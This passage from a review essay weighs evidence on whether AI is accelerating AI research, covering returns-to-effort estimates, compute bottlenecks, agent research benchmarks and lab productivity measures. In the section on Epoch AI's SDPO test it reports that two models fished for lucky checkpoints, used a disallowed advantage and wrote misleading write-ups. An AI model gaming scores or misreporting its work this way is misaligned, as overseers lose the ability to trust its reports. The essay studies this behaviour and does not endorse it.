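| Growth in efficiency per year | Returns if effort doubles each year | Returns if effort triples each year |
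|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The published figures therefore allow returns anywhere from well below the threshold of 1 to well above it.

Counting inference as research effort could lower the estimated returns further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Suppose inference grew a hundredfold over a year and averaged a tenth of research spending, while everything else tripled. Weighting each growth rate by its share of spending, total effort would have grown 4.3 times. If efficiency only tripled, the returns would be 0.76, compared with 1 if effort had also tripled.

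### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach's two figures suggest a possible bias in all these estimates. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and huge ones 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers it and then trains much larger models will record a fourfold gain, although part of that gain came from having more chips. If AI were improving software on a fixed stock of chips, the company would get only a 1.1-fold gain.

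Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In an example with a year between measurements, the usual method gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times, while a corrected method that holds compute fixed gives 2.5 times. If effort tripled over the same year, the correction would lower the returns from 1.1 to 0.8, across the threshold of 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even a small error matters when an estimate is so close to 1.

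A reply to the whole objection is that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers, or AI models, with a fixed stock of chips would look for different improvements, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Past gains would then understate what is possible without more compute.

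### Whether experiments hold research back

The most important dispute about past data concerns the compute used for experiments. If AI gave a company a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, the new researchers might design cleverer experiments, or learn from small experiments what used to take large ones. Or they might mostly wait for chips, because ideas about training large models need to be tested on models of roughly that size.

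Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much labour there is. At zero, more of either one is useless without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what AI would need for explosive growth in the quality of algorithms if the amount of compute stayed fixed. In the notation of the standard growth equation, where λ is the exponent on research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

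- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share of research effort must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, growth explodes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1 and labour's share is half, λ times that share is only 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows down. When σ is below 1, no value of λ produces an explosion. A negative β could, but Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

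The estimate of σ uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds to a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute by raising its compute per employee by more than 1 per cent, it is treating compute and labour as substitutes.

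Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. When they measured raw research compute, they got 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When they counted how many nearly full-size experiments a company could afford, they got −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of computation became cheaper, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to salaries.

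Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version is based on better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The data are also weak, most importantly on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include sales and office staff, and they inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

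Cunningham and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of the ratio of research compute to training compute. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90 per cent to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a released model. That makes the ratio nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two sources may define research and training differently. If the true ratio was constant over time, an error in it would not affect σ, because it would change every observation by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it was constant.

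You's figure gives some support to those who expect a bottleneck. A company would be unlikely to devote nine-tenths of its development compute to experiments if careful thought could replace them well. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share of compute is not the share of all research spending, and the figure reflects how human researchers work. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If it were better, the same chips would support many more useful experiments.

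### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to find out how far the present loop is from self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that merges many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes like this:

1. Efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so the returns are 1. To double efficiency, researchers have to double their effort.
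2. Across past models, doubling training compute has raised the index by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency does the same.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 more points on the index make AI useful enough to double research effort. That works out at about 15 per cent per point.

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

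The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies their useful work, at about 4. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, so the true average may be well below 9 per cent per point. In a survey they cite by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported an uplift of 1.4 to 2, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But an average over the whole period would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers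 far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent estimate. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and a loop that gives 9 per cent per point would already sustain itself. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable models bring in. That revenue pays for more chips, which could make progress accelerate even if the research loop alone could not.

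### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A single capability score cannot show whether AI is improving quickly at some things and slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training cheaper while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved no faster than before.

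They expect a narrow acceleration to come sooner than a broad one, and to occur mainly in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Breaking into computers probably belongs in that group, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works. So an acceleration too narrow to affect the economy much might still improve AI's hacking skills.

Even within AI research, AI will help with some tasks more than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by 45 per cent. Making it a million times as efficient cuts the total by just under half, which is the limit unless AI learns to improve the other process as well. Some improvements also have a low ceiling.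 For example, software that already uses chips at 50 per cent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company in a growth spurt might therefore see self-sustaining acceleration for months before it fades.

### Naam's case, and the choice of scale

The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the most sceptical recent reading of these data. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He thinks that real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that returns diminish sharply despite impressive results. Each further step takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. For example, if efficiency triples only when effort triples, a company that can no longer triple its staff and chips every year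 needs a good deal of AI labour before its progress speeds up at all.

Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the one by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that making the loop less than twice as strong would be enough. If the true uplift were 1.4 to 2, as in METR's survey, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, and most of the gap between the two estimates would disappear. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, remained agnostic and said that the case depends on many assumptions.

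One of those assumptions is the scale on which capability is measured. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points. If we plot points against compute, returns diminish severely, because each additional 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. But there is no particular reason to treat a point as the natural unit of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index, and on that scale ten times the compute yields about three million times the capability. The same data can therefore show returns diminishing severely or growing explosively, depending on the scale.

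This objection defeats any argument that relies on the shape of such a curve. It does not affect the 15 per cent test, because the scale cancels out. If each point on the index became two, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add about half as much to research. Naam's figure of 5 to 10 draws on the same model, so it can withstand the objection even if his more general remarks about diminishing returns do not.

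Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration, but whether progress has sped up again depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. However, one of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration, and a single increase in speed is not runaway acceleration, which would require the rate to keep rising.

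In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Recursive self-improvement might be the cause. But the commentator gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

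Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The later stages of training produced nearly all of that gain. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but the index's rise did not speed up as much.

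### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

In December 2026, Anthropic released its own loss figures and a statement relevant to the dispute, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

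This evidence supports the case for fast self-improvement. A software-only loop needs large capability gains without ever-larger training runs, and Anthropic seems to have had gains like these. The evidence also weakens the worry that new algorithms help only at greater scale.

But Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training all use it. This supports the other side, because Anthropic made its algorithmic progress while using a great deal of compute outside its final training runs. We therefore can't infer much from that progress about how fast the same researchers, or a thousand AI models in their place, would have advanced with a fixed number of chips.

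### The limits of the record

All of this evidence comes from a few companies over about a decade. These companies hire from one another and buy similar chips, so even the 27 observations that Whitfill and Wu collected are not fully independent.

The companies also keep the most useful figures secret. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast efficiency grows inside the companies, how those companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. When METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some of this information may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular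 figures on how a company allocates its compute and how much of its research AI performs, and includes a first set from Anthropic.

The remaining problem is that people did nearly all the research in the record, which more openness would not change. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to it before 2025. Staff and chip numbers also grew at broadly similar rates, so no company has shown what happens when its labour grows a hundredfold but its chips do not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Replacing some of the people with AI models would make the experiment cheaper.

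## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

Testers can give a whole research project to an AI agent and see how far it gets, which is a simpler experiment than varying a company's staff and chips. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Testers give it a problem, a way to judge the result, and a budget of time, money and chips, then compare its work with that of human experts. Nobody helps the agent, so the testers know how much of the work AI did, which is hard to measure inside a company.

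The results depend heavily on the kind of problem. In a well-specified optimisation problem, such as training a small model to a given accuracy as quickly as possible, someone has already decided what counts as an improvement, and a program can measure it. Open-ended research has no such score. For example, a researcher who wants to know why training a model to give harmful answers on one subject can make it behave badly on others has to decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when an approach has failed.

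### Problems with a score

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer tests each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. One of its discoveries made an operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. Total training time fell by only 1 per cent, which implies that the operation had accounted for about a twentieth of it. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so this was a small case of recursive self-improvement, but a 1 per cent saving does little to speed up the next round of improvement.

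The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar search to software-writing agents, which rewrite their own code and are then tested on programming problems. Their success rate on a standard set of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside the agents never changed, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process stayed fixed too. The rising score doesn't prove that the agents got better at rewriting themselves, though better programmers probably are better at it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents by a fixed procedure without getting better at producing them.

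By 2026, agents were running long series of training experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list several, including a search by the company Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. They also cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But people are more likely to publish successes than failures, so we can learn little from such a list about how often agents succeed or what the gains cost.

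METR (2026) tried to measure how much such gains cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the humans only below that budget. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,400. It then had six agents try to improve on the March 2026 record, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds.

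GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR measured their final programs again. The agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements, because training times vary a little from run to run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,000. By METR's very uncertain estimate of what human work costs, that corresponds to an improvement of a little over 1 per cent. METR calls the gains modest, although a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

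Optimisation takes judgement about which experiments to run, as well as programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. A model or a human expert describes each experiment in words, and a second AI model, the same one for everyone, writes the code and reports the results. The test has eight problems in AI development, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

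Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. This matters to the dispute over experimental compute because Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. A model that needs half as much computing to reach the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

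The models' final scores rose more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress on a problem slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert spends the second half of the budget on one last small improvement, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models are becoming able to find things experts can't. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much of AI research lacks.

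### A method hidden from the models

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a problem whose solutions could be scored but that seemed to need a new idea. Human researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong older one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for about four months, and no internet access.

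On a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the older technique. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from something the task's rules did not allow. Without those advantages, the figure was 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. The model may have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

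Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the scores that came out highest by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their techniques at length without making clear that the techniques had little effect or were mostly not new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research, which would use up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

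By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it had received for that name. Its score is therefore almost no evidence about whether it could have invented the technique. The experiment still tests whether a model can implement a known idea, and none of the models fully succeeded. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

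SDPO is a demanding comparison because journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked, so the models were competing with a success picked from many human attempts. Epoch AI did not give human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions, and most human teams might also have failed to find anything as good. The 15 per cent therefore measures how far Sol was from one good human idea, not from an ordinary researcher.

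### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score and gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for their own use of the model and further credit for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

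The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that technical errors would stop the agents. People helped only by fixing a bug in the software around the model, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

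The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' initial ideas, which resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificially generated datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were disappointing. In the second project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours remaining, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

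The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model acting as a referee. Over fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and its reviews included many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

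Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their set-up had been at fault. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a better dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach after spending months on the same questions. Several leaders of the study acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But blinding the graders probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, because both papers were too long for the conference to consider and AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints.

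An AI-written paper has done better at a conference workshop, where the standard was lower. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist, which wrote a paper that passed the workshop's first round of review. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that it reviewed three of the system's papers and passed one.

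### How long a task agents can finish

None of these tests has run long enough to show a trend in open-ended research. The longest record of agents' abilities is METR's time horizon, which covers software tasks and some AI research tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to how long the tasks take skilled people. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

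Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

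The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, so the test couldn't measure how much harder a task it could manage. The set also had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. However, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult as tasks that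 take them 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So the trend may overstate the progress of earlier models, and recent growth at the same rate is more impressive than the chart suggests.

Passing a task's tests is also easier than doing useful work. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests.

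METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is its own researchers' job, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

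### Bottleneck or lag

Judgement might continue to limit self-improvement however good AI becomes at programming, or agents might be improving at open-ended research in the same way as at engineering, some months behind.

There is good evidence for a lag, because many of the failures resemble ones that earlier models showed on easier work and later models overcame. On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 mistook noise for progress, while models released less than a year later made real improvements. In the two NeurIPS projects, engineering was expected to be the obstacle. Much of the damage there came from poor use of a budget and forgotten instructions, which look like faults that more training on long projects could reduce. Developers have also released stronger models since those runs.

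The argument that choosing research directions is a bottleneck is based on how models learn. Much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check each attempt in seconds. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree, so models have much less to practise on. If this argument is right, rapid progress on scored problems is weak evidence that progress on open-ended research will follow soon.

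The results from November suggest that any lag is longer than a few months. METR's update found the weakness in judgement several months after the NeurIPS projects. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. These tests can't rule out a lag of a year or two, which would still be short compared with the decades some sceptics have in mind.

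If AI can learn to recognise good research reliably before it can produce it, companies could use its verdicts as the reward that open-ended work lacks, and train models on that work much as they do on programming. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS projects found real faults that the agents failed to fix, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

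AI companies may not need agents to do open-ended research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If those decisions take little of a company's time, agents that only optimise could still greatly speed up the rest. But Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If human decisions and checking took a fifth of the time, research could never go more than five times as fast.

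### A decisive experiment

A better test would use dozens of unpublished questions, some scored and some open-ended. Teams of human researchers new to the questions would get the same budgets as the agents, and graders would not know whether a paper came from humans or agents. This would fix the biggest weaknesses of the two main studies, since Epoch AI compared its agents only with a published success, and Kirgis and colleagues used graders who knew where the papers came from.

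The testers would need to repeat the test every few months with new models and new questions, because published answers soon end up in training data. Having human teams work on each new set of questions would keep the results comparable. If agents were merely lagging, their open-ended papers would start to catch up with the human ones within a few rounds. If judgement were a bottleneck, agents would pull further ahead on scored problems while their open-ended papers stayed about as far behind.

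To test for self-improvement, researchers would also have to give an agent a fixed amount of computing to find better training methods, then use those methods to train its successor. They would then give the original and the successor equal computing budgets to find further improvements. If the successor found more, the first round would have raised the ability to improve AI, which Liu and colleagues say a rising score can't establish. The result would be more convincing if the advantage grew over several rounds and the methods also worked on larger models.

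Such experiments would be expensive. The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage project with academic partners, plans tests that use up to about 21,000 chip-hours each, seven times as many as Epoch AI gave each model. The agents will try to improve on methods people have used to train real models. The tests won't cover open-ended research, because a fixed program will score every attempt.

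## Measurements inside AI companies

An AI agent that can't run a research project alone may still greatly speed up the people who can. AI companies published some figures on this in 2026, and Anthropic let an outside organisation examine its internal records. These figures describe the self-improvement loop as it runs today, with people making the main decisions. Nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI, so every estimate of AI's effect relies on a comparison with earlier years or on what staff believe.

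### Code as a measure of research

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its working software, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). According to Anthropic, the amount of code per person stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

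Neither figure measures research progress. An engineer who specifies every detail of a program and one who types a single vague request both count as having Claude write their code. The eightfold rise measures quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong. If code turned into research at Anthropic the way it turned into releases in this study, an eightfold rise in code (about 2.8 × 2.8) would yield about 1.7 times as much research (1.3 × 1.3). That comparison is crude. Experiments don't need to be polished for customers, so research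 may increase by more than this.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues for a higher number (Kwa 2026). He finds that the uplift from coding agents is more than 2 in every standard economic model he tried, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. As a simplified example, if research output is the geometric mean of three inputs and code is one of them, eight times as much code gives twice as much research, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the effective increase in code is only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

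### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but people find it hard to judge how productive they would have been without AI. In the METR (2026) survey, respondents said AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR expected speed to exceed value, because when AI makes a task quick, people will do it even if it isn't worth much. Respondents also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think these answers are too high.

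Anthropic's staff have given much larger estimates, of fourfold in April 2026 and about twelvefold by October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise definition for such a claim. The uplift is 4 if Anthropic would find its current AI exactly as useful as having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful in April. Someone voting in a Slack poll may be thinking mainly of the tasks they give Claude, which are the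 ones it speeds up most.

If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the rise from 4 to 12 could still be informative even though both numbers are too high. But the two figures came from different exercises, so part of the rise may come from differences in the wording or in who chose to answer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined the company's records and interviewed about fifteen of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of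 its AI, mostly for analysing the data.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical method called item response theory estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model doesn't have to be run on every benchmark. To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The slope of the second line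 divided by the slope of the first gives the change in pace.

METR fitted trend lines that meet in October 2025 and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that point as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Epoch AI had already found that the pace of its own index nearly doubled from April 2024, so the earlier period was not especially slow for the industry. It may have been slow for Anthropic, however, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

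The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Markus Brinsa explains, it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

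A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company gains 15 points every year, and one unusually good model adds another 14 at once. The total for that year is 29, but the next year's gain is 15 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, a line of models more capable than its Opus models. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

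The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and preferred a version in which scores jump with Mythos and then climb 1.63 times as fast as before. That speedup is within METR's interval, so the disagreement is about how much of the gain will continue. A few more models would help settle it, because a single jump raises the average pace less as time passes.

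### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. By METR's central estimates, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

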